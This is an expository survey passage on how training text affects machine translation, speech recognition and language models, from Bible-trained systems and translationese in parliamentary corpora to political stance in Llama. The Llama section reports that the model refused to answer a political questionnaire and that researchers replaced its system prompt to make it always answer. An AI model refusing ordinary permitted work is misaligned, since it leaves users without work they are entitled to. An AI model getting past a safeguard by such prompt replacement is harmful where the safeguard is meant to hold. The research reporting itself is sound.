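Unfamiliar vocabulary was only part of the problem. Adding 1,983 word pairs from the dictionary raised the average test score only to about 4.9, whereas adding 300 of the dictionary's example sentences raised it to about 8.2. The sentences may have helped partly by showing the model what a short, everyday statement looks like. Sentence length mattered, since models trained on the shorter half of the religious sentences averaged about 3.3 on the dictionary test, while those trained on the longer half averaged only 1.2 despite having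 more text to learn from.

The best mixture combined the other sources with 600 dictionary sentences, repeated five times, and reached a BLEU score of 11.9. This was nearly three times the original score, but the translations may not have improved nearly as much. A native speaker gave translations from models trained on the Bible and *Watchtower* almost the same ratings for accuracy and fluency as translations from models also trained on 600 dictionary sentences. Rowe and colleagues suspect that both sets of translations were too poor for a reader to notice the improvement. The test sentences also came from the same dictionary as the added ones, which may have inflated the gain in BLEU.

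A word list can be more useful if developers first turn it into sentences. In *From Priest to Doctor*, Marashian, Rice and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the pretrained model mBART on Bible verses and tested it on medical and government text. They translated from English into Croatian, Icelandic, Maltese and Polish, and also into Ukrainian for government text only. These languages are not short of text, but mBART had not seen them in pretraining, and the researchers used only the Bible as parallel data. The models averaged 1.3 BLEU on medical text and 0.9 on government text.

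The simplest remedy worked best. The researchers replaced each word in English medical or government sentences with its dictionary translation and trained the model on the results. These artificial sentences kept English word order and often had the wrong inflections, but they raised the averages to 13.5 and 5.8.

One medical instruction was to use the other eye medicine last if it is an ointment. The Bible-trained model translated this into Maltese, which Google Translate turned back into English as saying that if the other woman is someone else, "she should be punished in the end". The back-translation may have altered the wording, but the meaning is clearly wrong. Even the improved model called the ointment an infusion, and Marashian and colleagues warn against using such systems for medical advice.

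### Traces of scripture in Guarani Mbya and Yucatec Maya translations

About 8,000 people speak Guarani Mbya, mostly in the south and south-east of Brazil. In *Quantifying the Ethical Dilemma of Using Culturally Toxic Training Data*, Domingues, Pinhanez and colleagues (2024) tried to find out how much Bible text improves a Guarani Mbya translator and how much of that text appears in the translations. They fine-tuned copies of a pretrained German–English translation model to translate Guarani Mbya into English, using two corpora. One was the New Testament. The other, which they call Dictionary, contained example sentences from a dictionary, traditional stories and some teaching material.

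The table gives average BLEU on 300 Dictionary sentences and 970 verses, none of which were in the training text.

| Fine-tuned on | Dictionary test | Bible test |
|---|---|---|
| 6,340 verses in Guarani Mbya | 7 | 24 |
| 162,225 verses in 39 Indigenous languages | 6 | 16 |
| 3,155 Dictionary sentences | 11 | 3 |
| The Guarani Mbya verses, then Dictionary | 15 | 11 |
| Both together | 15 | 28 |

The Dictionary corpus was half the size of the Guarani Mbya Bible corpus but led to better everyday translations. In a further experiment, 1,000 Dictionary sentences worked as well as the 6,340 verses. Adding scripture from other languages did not help, even though there was 25 times as much of it. Everyday text was more useful per sentence, but there was so little of it that adding the Guarani Mbya verses to the Dictionary sentences still raised the everyday score from 11 to 15.

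The copy trained only on the Bible produced translations that sounded biblical even when they were completely wrong. It translated "long ago there lived a giant" as "there were two men in the crowd", and "is your father at home?" as "but what do you want me to do for you". The copy trained on both corpora translated the sentence about the giant perfectly. Domingues and colleagues checked all 300 of its outputs on the Dictionary test and flagged 14, or 4.7%, as possibly containing traces of the Bible.

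Only two of the 14 mentioned Jesus. In one, "he killed three tapirs" became "he killed three of the jesus". Others were less explicit. The model added a stone and a tomb to a sentence about a man who opens a door in a rock cliff, and changed "but his foot stuck too" to "once again he washed his feet". It got some words right in these sentences but filled in the rest with scenes from the New Testament.

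The figure of 4.7% is probably too high. The "prayer" in one flagged output, "small tree with adjective subordinate prayer", is more likely to be a mistranslated grammatical note than a trace of scripture. The Portuguese word *oração* means both "prayer" and "clause", and the researchers had used a commercial translation service to translate most of the Dictionary corpus from Portuguese into English. The copy trained only on that corpus also picked up a dictionary abbreviation, inserting "lit.", for "literally", into a sentence about a wound.

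A master's thesis from the University of Washington, *On the Ethics and Linguistic Impacts of Using the Bible* (2026), reports less encouraging results for translation from Yucatec Maya into Spanish. It compares two pretrained models, each fine-tuned on seven mixtures ranging from no Bible text to only Bible text. Translation quality fell as the Bible's share rose, steadily for one model and somewhat unevenly for the other. Larger amounts of mostly biblical data did not help either model.

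This does not necessarily contradict the Guarani Mbya result. Domingues and colleagues kept all their everyday sentences and added verses, whereas a higher Bible share can also mean less everyday text. The Maya results do show that translations can get worse without taking on a biblical style. The thesis compared the outputs with biblical Spanish in meaning and in typical word sequences. The drift in meaning was negligible except when one of the models was trained only on a subset of the Bible data. But a few biblical outputs may barely change an average over many, so such a measure might miss errors as rare as those in Guarani Mbya.

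### Objections from Indigenous communities

For some speakers, even a rare biblical phrase in a translation is worse than an ordinary mistake. Domingues and colleagues call the Bible "culturally toxic" here because missionaries used translations of it to try to convert Indigenous peoples, often alongside violence and the suppression of their cultures. They cite a Dakota author who describes the Bible as a tool of colonisation, and a Californian Indigenous writer who names "the bottle and the bible" as two tools of genocide. A translation model that inserts Jesus into a traditional story about hunting tapirs would repeat a small part of that history. Domingues and colleagues also acknowledge that the Bible is sacred to many people, including members of Indigenous communities.

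These are individual authors' published views, and they do not establish what most speakers of any one language want. The Maya thesis includes a survey of 84 speakers of Yucatec Maya, who broadly supported the development of machine translation but were concerned about colonial training data, control over their own data and outsiders who extract a community's knowledge. Though small, the survey suggests that some speakers want the technology but object to how developers obtain the text for it.

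For many languages, there may be too little text to build a usable translation system without scripture. News about Africa appears almost entirely in English, French or Arabic, so people who speak only an African language cannot read it. Adelani and colleagues consider this especially serious in a crisis. Domingues and colleagues got their best translator for everyday Guarani Mbya by training on Bible text.

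Even so, they advise against releasing that translator to the general public and recommend the version trained only on the Dictionary corpus instead. If a community urgently needs translation, they would offer the better system to people who understand the risk and monitor its output, and they leave the final decision to the speakers. A filter for words such as "Jesus" would catch the obvious cases but would probably miss the washed feet. *Exploring Performance Variations in Finetuned Translators of Ultra-Low Resource Languages* (2025) takes a stricter approach, excluding the Bible and all other religious text and using only material whose writers had consented.

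New translations can make the choice easier. The professional translators who worked with Adelani and colleagues needed one to four months to produce 5,000 to 8,000 news sentences per language, which is more than enough for the gains described above. That is a modest amount of work for a language with millions of speakers. It could be much harder for Guarani Mbya, which has so little text that a few thousand sentences would be a large addition, and which may have few professional translators.

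*Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages* (Pratap, Tjandra and colleagues, 2023) describes a project at Meta that trained speech models on recordings of the New Testament. The researchers consulted Christian ethicists, who concluded that most Christians would not consider the text too sacred for machine learning. Their conclusion addresses a possible religious objection but not the historical one that Domingues and colleagues raise.

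### Speech recognisers trained on the New Testament

Meta's Massively Multilingual Speech project is the main case in which training on scripture seems to have had little effect on the wording of the output. The researchers matched recordings of the New Testament to its text in 1,107 languages, producing 44,700 hours of speech data, or about 40 hours per language. The speech recognisers trained on these recordings learned almost entirely from people reading one book aloud.

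To test for religious bias, Pratap and colleagues listed the words in each language that were at least twice as frequent in the New Testament data as in general web text. They then had the recognisers trained on scripture transcribe recordings from FLEURS, a dataset in which people read Wikipedia articles aloud, and gave the same recordings to recognisers trained on other FLEURS data. If training on scripture had biased the first group, listed words should have made up a larger share of its output than of the second group's.

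Listed words made up a slightly larger share of the output of the recognisers trained on the New Testament, by an average of 0.7 percentage points across 51 languages. That share was much lower than in the New Testament itself.

Automatic word lists are crude, though. The English one included "you", "that" and "they", and a Mongolian speaker found that most of the listed words behind the large difference in Mongolian were ordinary vocabulary. Common words like these can hide a change in a few religious ones or create a difference unrelated to religion, so it is useful to check individual words. In English, both recognisers produced "jesus" at the same rate, and neither produced "christ" or "lord". There was a real effect in Persian, where the recogniser trained on scripture wrote the words for "Jesus" and "spirit" in four places across the test recordings and the other recogniser never used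 them.

Audio probably leaves less room for fallback because it largely determines the words. In translation, "book" and "scroll" may both be plausible for the same source word, but a recogniser given a clear recording of "book" is unlikely to write "scroll", however often that word appeared in its training data. In the mixture formula, p(y | x, g) is then nearly the same for every kind of text g, so the weights hardly matter. A recogniser also learns mainly which sounds go with which letters, and that relationship is the same in scripture as in an encyclopedia.

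The design of the recognisers may also help. Meta used wav2vec 2.0, a type of network that developers usually fine-tune to assign letters to short slices of sound. Unlike a neural translator, the fine-tuned network does not predict each word from the words it has already produced, so one mistaken word is less likely to lead to a biblical sentence.

Tests of Meta's speech synthesisers, which turn text into audio, offer some support for this explanation, since their input also specifies the words. Pratap and colleagues tested them in 61 languages by having a recogniser transcribe the artificial speech. The transcripts had 11.1% of characters wrong for New Testament text and 11.3% for Wikipedia text. The two tests used different sentences, so these rates are only roughly comparable, but performance did not collapse as it did in the translation experiments.

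This explanation also implies a limit, because a recogniser has to rely more on what it learned about likely text when the words in a recording are less clear. The FLEURS test recordings contain a good deal of noise and echo, but the speakers were still reading real sentences. A recording of nonsense syllables would be a closer equivalent of typing "dog" 19 times.

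## Parliamentary proceedings and the traces of translation

The English and Guarani Mbya versions of the New Testament are both translations, so a model trained on them learns from text that is both religious and translated. Experiments on scripture alone cannot separate the two influences. Parliamentary proceedings let researchers compare original and translated text of the same kind. In the Canadian record, some French speeches were given in French, while others are translations from English, often from the same debate. Researchers have used this mixture to study how translation changes a text and what a system learns from translated text.

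### From speech to parallel text

The most widely used collection is Europarl, which Philipp Koehn compiled from the proceedings of the European Parliament since 1996. Members may speak any of the European Union's 24 official languages, though many choose English, which is often not their first language. According to Rabinovich, Wintner and Lewinsohn (2015), in *A Parallel Corpus of Translationese*, members edit the transcripts of their speeches before translation begins. The official original can therefore differ considerably from what the member said in the chamber.

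The Canadian Hansard, the record of Canada's parliament, probably has the same problem. Rabinovich and colleagues cite a study of the British Hansard, whose transcripts leave out hesitations and unfinished utterances. Its transcribers and editors also replace some of the speakers' words and grammar with more conservative, formal variants. A remark like "we've, er, got to sort this out" might appear as "we must resolve this matter".

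Translators then stay close to the edited text. Bestgen (2022) notes in *Comparing Formulaic Language in Human and Machine Translation* that the criteria for translating European Parliament debates allow no omissions or additions. Newspaper translators have more freedom. In one of Bestgen's examples, a question in a French article about how far property rights will go becomes "Own or share? Is there any limit to property?" in the published English version. A French sentence from the European Parliament about reforming fisheries policy is translated almost phrase by phrase. Training on parliamentary text therefore exposes a system to rather literal translation as well as the vocabulary of debates.

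Researchers studying the effects of translation need to know which language each speaker used. Europarl's language labels are often missing and sometimes contradict one another. Rabinovich and colleagues compared the labels across five language versions of the proceedings and kept only the sentence pairs on which all five agreed. This left about 347,000 English–French pairs. Their Hansard corpus, which covers 2001 to 2009, has 6.6 million pairs, about four-fifths of them originally English.

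### The components of translationese

*Translationese* is the usual name for the measurable differences between translated text and text first written in the same language. The linguist Martin Gellerstam used the term in a 1986 study of Swedish novels translated from English, and regarded the differences as a statistical pattern, not a sign of poor translation. Wintner (2016), in *Translationese*, distinguishes traces of the source language from features that supposedly occur in all translations. Researchers usually name three of the latter: simplification, explicitation and normalisation.

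*Simplification* includes using a smaller vocabulary, for example by translating several synonyms with the same word. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020) compared two samples of Chinese news of about 22,270 words each. The number of different words was 19.3% of the total in the sample originally written in Chinese and 17.1% in the sample translated from English.

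*Explicitation* means spelling out what the source only implies. A translator may write "the man" where the source has "he", or add a "therefore" between two sentences whose connection the source leaves to the reader. Koppel and Ordan (2011), in *Translationese and Its Dialects*, found that "therefore" was nearly twice as frequent in Europarl's translated English as in its original English, and "moreover" more than four times as frequent.

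*Normalisation* is a preference for the conventional forms of the target language. If a member called the budget a bathtub with the plug out, a translator might write that it was losing money.

*Interference* is the trace that the source language leaves in a translation. English speakers in the Canadian parliament often say "a couple of", but the phrase is much less common in English translated from French. Kurokawa, Goutte and Isabelle (2009), in *Automatic Detection of Translated Text and its Impact on Machine Translation*, suggest that translators rarely use it because French has no direct equivalent.

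It is often unclear which component a feature belongs to. Kurokawa and colleagues also found that "the" was more common in English translated from French, which they attribute to interference, since French uses more articles than English. But Koppel and Ordan found a similar excess in newspaper articles translated from Greek, Hebrew and Korean. Korean has no definite article, so interference may not fully explain the excess, although Koppel and Ordan pooled Korean with Greek and Hebrew, which do have one. They suggest that explicitation could also produce the pattern, because replacing "he" with "the man" adds a "the".

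Researchers still do not agree on why these features arise. *Translationese as a Rational Response to Translation Task Difficulty* (2026) proposes that they reflect the mental effort of translating, and tests whether the difficulty of a passage predicts how translated the result looks.

### Recognising a translation from its function words

Kurokawa and colleagues used labelled examples to train programs called classifiers to tell originals from translations in the Canadian Hansard. The best classifier for English text used pairs of adjacent words. It was right about 90% of the time on passages of varying length, compared with about 50% for guessing, and 77% of the time on single sentences.

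Some of the most useful word pairs were parts of party names, which the record prints beside the speakers' names. Members of the Bloc Québécois tend to speak French, while the Canadian Alliance was strongest in the English-speaking west, so the classifier could partly rely on who was speaking. The researchers therefore replaced nouns, verbs and other content words with labels for their parts of speech. Accuracy was still about 85%, so party and subject matter cannot account for most of the result.

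Koppel and Ordan ignored content words and counted only 300 function words, such as "of", "the" and "which", in Europarl passages of about 2,000 words. A classifier using these counts distinguished translated from original English with 96.7% accuracy. A second classifier identified which of five languages a passage was translated from with 92.7% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. Most of its errors were confusions among Italian, French and Spanish, and it recognised 192 of the 200 passages translated from Finnish.

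The traces of one source language can mislead a classifier trained on another. For example, "me" is much rarer in translations from Finnish than in original English, but more frequent in translations from German. A classifier trained to recognise translations from one Romance language detected translations from another with 84.5 to 91.5% accuracy, but translations from Finnish with only 56 to 60%. Using the 20 function words that best separated translations from originals across all five languages raised accuracy above 80% even in the Finnish cases, so translations from the different languages share some traces.

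Accuracy dropped similarly when the kind of text changed. Koppel and Ordan's Europarl classifier was 64.8% accurate on newspaper articles, and a classifier trained on the articles was 58.8% accurate on Europarl. However, the translated articles were from Greek, Hebrew and Korean, so the source languages had changed as well as the genre.

*Unsupervised Identification of Translationese* (Rabinovich and Wintner, 2016) removed this complication by using only original English and English translated from French. The table gives the percentage of passages that the paper's function-word classifiers labelled correctly, with one row per training corpus and one column per test corpus.

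| Trained on | Europarl | Hansard | Literary classics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europarl | 94.7 | 60.8 | 56.2 |
| Hansard | 59.7 | 98.1 | 58.7 |
| Literary classics | 64.3 | 61.5 | 97.3 |

Even between the two parliaments, accuracy was only about 60%, although the genre and both languages were the same. The markers of translation seem to depend partly on the institution. Across 2,000 passages from Europarl, "ladies and gentlemen" appeared 1,258 times in the translations and 12 times in the originals. The phrase is an excellent clue in that corpus, but it reflects how French-speaking members address the chamber and would be rare in a novel.

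More varied training data did not solve the problem, as classifiers trained on two of the three corpora reached only 60 to 64% accuracy on the third. Koppel and Ordan trained and tested a classifier on Europarl and the newspaper articles together, obtained 90.5% accuracy, and concluded that some traces of translation are shared across genres. Some are, including "the" and several connectives, but the low accuracy on held-out corpora suggests that their classifier may also have learned separate markers for each corpus.

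Rabinovich and Wintner's alternative needs no labelled translations from the corpus under study. They represented each passage of 2,000 words as a point whose coordinates were the weighted frequencies of its function words, and used the k-means algorithm to divide the points into two groups. The algorithm starts from two provisional centres, assigns each point to the nearer one, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats these steps until the groups settle. It tries to minimise the total squared distance between the points and their centres:

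E = Σ_i Σ_{x ∈ C_i} ‖x − m_i‖²

Here C_i is a group and m_i is its centre. The result depends on the starting centres, so the researchers ran the algorithm five times and kept the grouping with the lowest E. One group was mostly originals and the other mostly translations. The grouping was correct for about 89% of passages in each of the two parliamentary corpora, 88% in a small corpus of TED talks, and 79% in the literary classics. Combining several kinds of feature by voting raised accuracy on Europarl to 94%.

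K-means does not identify which group contains the translations. To label the groups, Rabinovich and Wintner compared each group's function words with those typical of originals and translations in labelled samples from Europarl and the Hansard. This method labelled the groups correctly every time, even for the talks and the literature, so it detected markers that hold across these corpora.

When the researchers mixed passages from both parliaments, the algorithm grouped them by parliament instead of by translation status. About 94% of the passages landed in the group for their own parliament, while the match with translation status was 50.3%, no better than chance. The researchers had to separate the parliaments first and then divide each one, which brought accuracy back to 91%. When they added literary passages, the accuracy of this two-step method was only 67.5%. Translation leaves a consistent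 mark on a text, but the corpus the text comes from evidently leaves a stronger one, even in common words such as "of" and "which".

### Translation direction in training and test data

A parallel corpus need not record which side is the original, and developers usually train on all of it for both translation directions. To test whether the original language matters, Kurokawa and colleagues divided the Hansard by original language and trained phrase-based statistical systems on each part and on the whole. The BLEU scores for translation from French into English are below.

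| Training data | Test sentences originally French | Test sentences originally English |
|---|---|---|
| Originally French (0.9 million pairs) | 36.2 | 30.5 |
| Originally English (3.6 million pairs) | 33.7 | 36.8 |
| Both (4.5 million pairs) | 36.1 | 36.1 |

On sentences that were originally French, the system trained on originally French text did as well as the one trained on everything, with a fifth of the data. It also beat the system trained on four times as much originally English text. But the originally English data gave the best result on originally English sentences, even though the system was then turning translated French back into English. The benefit therefore comes from a match between the training and test text. People mostly need to translate original text, so data translated in the same direction as the task is usually the better match.

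Kurokawa and colleagues then used a classifier to guess each test sentence's original language and sent the sentence to the matching system. This raised the overall score by about 0.6 BLEU over the system trained on everything, almost exactly as much as using the true labels. They doubt that readers would notice the difference.

*Données bilingues pour la TAS français-anglais* (Ozdowska, 2009) also found that French-to-English translation improved with data that was originally in French. According to Rabinovich and Wintner, Gennadi Lembersky and colleagues later confirmed the effect of direction for more language pairs. Lembersky's group also found that the part of a statistical system that checks whether its output reads like the target language works better when trained on translations than on original text. A likely reason is that the system's output is scored against reference translations,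 and output that resembles translated text matches them better.

The direction of translation also matters in test sets, where it can make systems look better than they are. WMT, an annual machine translation competition, used to save money by running each news test set in both directions. About half of the articles were originally written in each language, so in a test from Chinese into English, about half of the Chinese input was a translation of English news.

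Zhang and Toral (2019), in *The Effect of Translationese in Machine Translation Test Sets*, separated the half of each test set originally written in the source language from the half translated into it, for 17 translation directions over three years. Human judges had rated the systems' translations from 0 to 100. In every direction and year, the best system scored lower on originals than on the full test set. The difference ranged from 0.1 points for Russian to English in 2018 to 13.4 for English to Turkish in 2017, and was generally larger where translation quality was poorer. Using only originals also changed some rankings. In the 2016 Russian-to-English contest, PROMT's rule-based system rose from fifth place to joint first.

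In 2018, Hassan and colleagues reported that their system translated Chinese news as well as professionals did. Their WMT test set mixed text originally written in Chinese with text that had been translated from English. Läubli and colleagues had five people compare the system's output with the professional translations. The human translations ranked significantly higher on text originally written in Chinese. On text translated from English, the system ranked slightly higher, but the difference was not significant. The 2019 WMT competition used only texts originally written in the source language.

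### Tagging training pairs by origin

If the training data contains both original and translated text in the target language, a system could in principle learn to write either. In *Translationese as a Language in "Multilingual" NMT*, Riley, Caswell and colleagues (2019) used labels to select which kind it writes. They wanted to translate original English into French that reads like original French. No training pair is an example of this, because at least one side of every pair is a translation.

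The researchers first trained a classifier to recognise whether a French sentence was original or translated. Because they lacked enough labelled human translations, they used French news as examples of original text and machine translations of English news as examples of translated text. The classifier labelled the French side as original in 47% of the 41 million English–French training pairs. The researchers added a tag to those pairs and trained a single Transformer on the whole set. When translating, they could include the tag to request natural French or omit it to get French in the style of a translation. Like the source labels in *CTRL*, the tag steers the model towards one kind of text, so it does not have to average over both.

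On test sentences originally written in English, using a tag to request natural French lowered the BLEU score to 41.5, from 43.9 for an ordinary untagged system. French speakers still preferred the tagged system's translations. They judged them more fluent in 31.9% of comparisons, less fluent in 26.6%, and equally fluent in the rest. They also rated them higher for adequacy, by 4.72 to 4.51 on a six-point scale. The untagged system translated "tax free" literally as *libre d'impôt*, which French documents seldom use, while the tagged system wrote *pas imposable* ("not taxable").

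Asking the tagged system for translated style had the opposite effect on BLEU, raising it to 44.6, since the references are themselves translations.

The judges modestly preferred the natural output, but they often disagreed with one another. The improvement in adequacy may not come from naturalness, since the same system's output in translated style scored 4.67, not significantly different from the natural output's 4.72. Riley and colleagues suggest that separating the two kinds of French helped the system learn both. The natural output used a slightly more varied vocabulary, but its sentence lengths followed those of the English as closely as before.

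For English to German, which had only about 5 million training pairs, the tag lowered BLEU on originally English sentences from 36.3 to 28.3. The researchers did not ask people to judge the German output, so it is unknown whether readers would have preferred it.

Bogoychev and Sennrich (2019), in *Domain, Translationese and Noise in Synthetic Data for Neural Machine Translation*, found a similar conflict between BLEU scores and readers' judgments in systems that did not use tags. They gave one French-to-English system extra training on genuine English news paired with machine-made French translations, and another extra training on genuine French news paired with machine-made English translations. On sentences originally written in French, the second system had the higher BLEU score in all six test sets. Native English speakers still rated the first system, whose extra English text was written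 by people, as more fluent, by 4.05 to 3.60 on a five-point scale.

### Separating translation from subject matter

Original and translated texts also tend to be about different things. In the WMT test sets, the French news includes local stories such as elections in Quebec, while the English news is mostly American or international. The two halves that Zhang and Toral compared therefore contained different stories, and some of the gap between them may be due to subject matter. Kurokawa and colleagues argue that the Hansard is uniform enough for their result to be a pure effect of translation, but their classifier picked up party names, which suggests that it is less uniform than that.

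Riley and colleagues faced the same difficulty. Their classifier was trained on French news as original text and translated English news as translated text, so it could have learned to recognise French politics. They therefore trained a second classifier on French news and the same news translated into English and back, which kept the subjects constant. On human translations, the second classifier had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.68, compared with 0.81 for the first. Tags from the second classifier did not improve BLEU, even when the requested style matched the reference, whereas tags from the first improved it by 0.5 points on average. The first classifier's tags may thus have carried information about subject as well as style. But round-trip machine translation imitates human translation imperfectly, which could also explain the second classifier's weaker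 results.

Koppel and Ordan counted only function words, which removes most of the subject matter but not the genre or the institution, since Rabinovich and Wintner's algorithm could tell the two parliaments apart using function words alone.

Bogoychev and Sennrich designed a test to compare the influence of subject matter with that of translation. They trained one language model on English news and another on French news that a machine had translated into English. They then tested both on English news that people had translated into French and a machine had translated back into English. This text covered the subjects of English news but had the traits of a translation. The first model should predict it better if subject matter has more influence, and the second should if translation does.

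The first model's perplexity was 98.0 and the second's was 99.7, so the two influences roughly cancelled out. (The researchers calculated perplexity per sentence, so these figures cannot be compared with those given earlier.) On English news that had never been translated, the first model did much better, with a perplexity of 101.9 against 118.7.

The comparison may have been unfair to the second model, because it trained on machine translations that were less fluent than normal text. The French half of the experiment suggests that training on such text makes a model's predictions worse. In that half, the test text was English news translated into French by people, and one model had trained on English news machine-translated into French. Both the subjects and the marks of translation should have favoured that model, but the model trained on ordinary French news still predicted the text slightly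 better (114.0 to 118.0). If the English model was hurt in the same way, translation has a larger effect than the near tie implies.

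## Parliamentary debate as training data: register and political stance

Inuktitut, an Inuit language of the Canadian Arctic, has far less text outside parliamentary records than English or French. Most of the Inuktitut–English text that developers can train on comes from the Legislative Assembly of Nunavut, a territory with about 36,000 inhabitants in 2016, which publishes its debates in both languages. In *The Nunavut Hansard Inuktitut–English Parallel Corpus 3.0 with Preliminary Machine Translation Results*, Joanis, Knowles and colleagues (2020) aligned 687 days of debate from 1999 to 2017 into about 1.3 million sentence pairs. To their knowledge, this was the largest parallel corpus for any Indigenous language of the Americas. A typical pair begins "Mr. Speaker, this government is taking concrete action". Since about 2005, each version has been a transcript of either the speaker or the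 live interpretation, so some of the text is interpreters' speech.

Systems trained on scripture often have too little data as well as the wrong kind. The Nunavut Hansard is large enough for a system to translate debates fairly well, so if the same system does badly on other text, the kind of text is a more likely cause.

### Translating Inuktitut news after training on debates

The 2020 WMT competition included translation between Inuktitut and English. The training data was almost entirely debates, but the development and test sets combined recent debates with articles from *Nunatsiaq News*, an online news site. In *Facebook AI's WMT20 News Translation Task Submission*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2020) report separate BLEU scores for debates and news. The first two rows below cover the whole development set. For the other rows, they fine-tuned on three-quarters of it and tested on the rest.

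| System | Into English: debates | Into English: news | Into Inuktitut: debates | Into Inuktitut: news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 42.4 | 19.2 | 24.5 | 5.3 |
| With machine-made training pairs | 43.3 | 24.1 | 24.8 | 5.5 |
| Same system, held-out quarter | 46.1 | 24.3 | 27.6 | 5.4 |
| After fine-tuning | 47.3 | 31.1 | 28.9 | 14.5 |
| Final system | 49.0 | 32.8 | 28.9 | 16.6 |

Scores for translation into Inuktitut are lower partly because one Inuktitut word can correspond to a whole English phrase, so a small error in the word lowers the score more. BLEU scores on different test texts are also not strictly comparable. Knowles, Stewart and colleagues (2020) give the same warning in *NRC Systems for the 2020 Inuktitut–English News Translation Task*, but their systems trained only on debates showed a similar gap when translating into Inuktitut, and they considered the gap too large to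 be an accident of the test sets.

The machine-made pairs came mainly from *back-translation*, in which a system translates genuine text in the target language into the source language, and developers train on the resulting pairs. English news is plentiful, so this method raised the score for translating news into English by 4.9 points and the score for debates by 0.9. Using the method for translation into Inuktitut requires genuine Inuktitut text. Chen and colleagues had less of it outside the parallel corpus than inside, and the gain on news was 0.2 points. Knowles and colleagues back-translated English news and European Parliament speeches together, which worked better than using either alone. This raised their score for translating news into English by up to 8.0 points and changed the debate score only slightly.

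Real news sentences helped most. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a separate system for each domain on development sentences from that domain. News scores rose by 6.8 points for translation into English and 9.1 into Inuktitut, while debate scores rose by just over 1 point in each direction. The small gain on debates may reflect changes in the debates over time. Knowles and colleagues note that systems translate recent debates better after training on recent ones, perhaps because subjects, names or transcription practices have shifted.

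### The evidence for parliamentary phrasing

A system might score low on news simply because it lacks the vocabulary, so low scores do not show that its translations sounded like speeches to a legislature. There is little direct evidence that parliamentary phrasing carried over. Hernandez and Nguyen (2020), in *The Ubiqus English-Inuktitut System for WMT20*, suspected that their system had overfitted to the Hansard, because it scored 19.4 BLEU on debates and 4.7 on articles from *Inuktitut* magazine. But they had nobody to assess the Inuktitut output and printed no sample translations. Chen and colleagues also report only scores, so neither paper gives an example like the Luganda novel that became a scroll.

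Adding English–Finnish pairs to Hernandez and Nguyen's training data raised the magazine score to 7.6 and barely changed the debate score. These pairs contained no Inuktitut, so the system's weakness on magazine text may have come partly from how it processed unfamiliar English.

Tagging experiments provide some indirect evidence of fallback. Knowles and colleagues added a third of the news development sentences to their training data and tagged each source sentence as debate or news. The tags raised the news score by 1.4 to 2.4 points for translation into Inuktitut and hardly changed the debate score. A tag adds no vocabulary, so the untagged system had probably learned some better translations that it did not use. However, the tags made no difference to the news score for translation into English. Chen and colleagues found no benefit from tags in either direction, perhaps because their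 training pairs included no news.

Chen and colleagues trained a language model on Inuktitut text that was mostly debates, and its perplexity was 34.9 on debates and 81.7 on news. On the English versions of the same texts, an English model trained on news had perplexities of 29.7 on debates and 25.3 on news, which suggests that the news was not much harder in itself. The Inuktitut model was evidently better at predicting debates because it was trained mostly on them, though the perplexities don't show which phrases a translation system would carry over.

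### Adapting Llama to the speeches of one party group

A complete record of parliamentary debate includes opposing speeches on most subjects, so it has no single stance for a model to learn, unlike government-scripted news. Chalkidis and Brandl (2024, *Llama meets EU*) trained models on speeches from one side at a time to test whether the content of speeches can change a model's stance.

Researchers collected about 87,000 speeches given in the European Parliament between 2009 and 2023. Members sit in groups of national parties with similar politics. The researchers fine-tuned five copies of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, each on the speeches of one group. They presented each speech as the answer to a question of the form "What is your opinion on [debate title]?"

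They then gave the copies EUandI, a questionnaire published before the 2019 European election to help voters find a party that shares their views. It has 22 statements, such as "Euthanasia should be legalised", each with five possible answers from complete disagreement to complete agreement. The parties' own answers were available for comparison. The original Llama refused to give an opinion on any statement, so the researchers replaced its system prompt with three alternatives that told it always to answer, and combined the results.

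The copies trained on speeches by the Greens and by the far-right Identity and Democracy group came close to those groups' positions, both in the options they chose and in the reasons they wrote. For the left-wing GUE/NGL group, only the written reasons matched well, and they were slightly more favourable to the EU than the group itself. The social democrats' copy gave similar results but was slightly less favourable to the EU than its group. The copy trained on the centre-right European People's Party deviated clearly from the party's answers, even though it was trained on 25,455 speeches, almost four times as many as the Greens' copy.

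Chalkidis and Brandl suggest that the EPP and the social democrats are harder to imitate because they include a wider range of views. A check on German parties fits this explanation. When the researchers tried to infer each party's answers themselves from its published justifications, they were right 90% of the time for the Greens but 75% for the Christian Democrats, who belong to the EPP.

All five copies started from the same model and differed only in the speeches they were trained on, so this is good evidence that political text can change a model's stance. It is less clear whether the change carries over to other kinds of text, because the training questions and the questionnaire both asked for opinions on political subjects. Asking the models to summarise a scientific article or give cooking advice would be a stricter test.

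Fine-tuning on the speeches may also have brought out political positions that Llama had already learned, instead of teaching it new ones. When the researchers gave the original model only a party's name and country, it predicted the answers of Green parties with 81% accuracy.

The measurements have problems too. The copies sometimes chose one option and then argued for the opposite, so the researchers had to judge the written reasons by hand. Many speeches were machine translations into English, and some dated from ten years before the questionnaire or four years after it.

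### Translation quality and perplexity by party

Two later studies do no training and instead compare how existing models handle the speeches of different groups. For the first, *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs*, Lerner and Yvon (2025) built 21-EuroParl, a collection of 72,234 sentences from the European Parliament, each in 21 languages and labelled with the speaker's party. They had five models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families translate the 23,386 sentences from 2011 in all 420 translation directions between those languages.

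Quality scores are not comparable across languages, so the researchers used a ranking method called the Borda count. For each pair of languages, the worst-translated of the eight groups gets 0 points, the next gets 1, and so on up to 7. A group's score is its average over all pairs. If party made no difference, every group would average about 3.5. The researchers produced one ranking with BLEU and another with COMET, a trained model that scores a translation against both the source and a reference.

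The second study, *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (Lerner and Yvon, 2026), measured perplexity on the same sentences. It compared base models, which have only been through pretraining, with versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. The table gives the results of both studies for Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters.

| Group | Translation rank, COMET | Translation rank, BLEU | Perplexity, base | Perplexity, instruction-tuned |
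|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUE/NGL (radical left) | 0.34 | 1.06 | 19.7 | 22.7 |
| S&D (social democrats) | 5.47 | 5.08 | 17.7 | 20.4 |
| Greens/EFA | 1.06 | 3.81 | 21.0 | 24.4 |
| ALDE (liberals) | 5.16 | 4.73 | 20.6 | 23.8 |
| EPP (centre right) | 5.81 | 4.65 | 17.8 | 20.4 |
| ECR (conservatives) | 4.32 | 3.33 | 21.6 | 24.9 |
| EFD (Eurosceptic right) | 3.44 | 3.33 | 17.9 | 20.5 |
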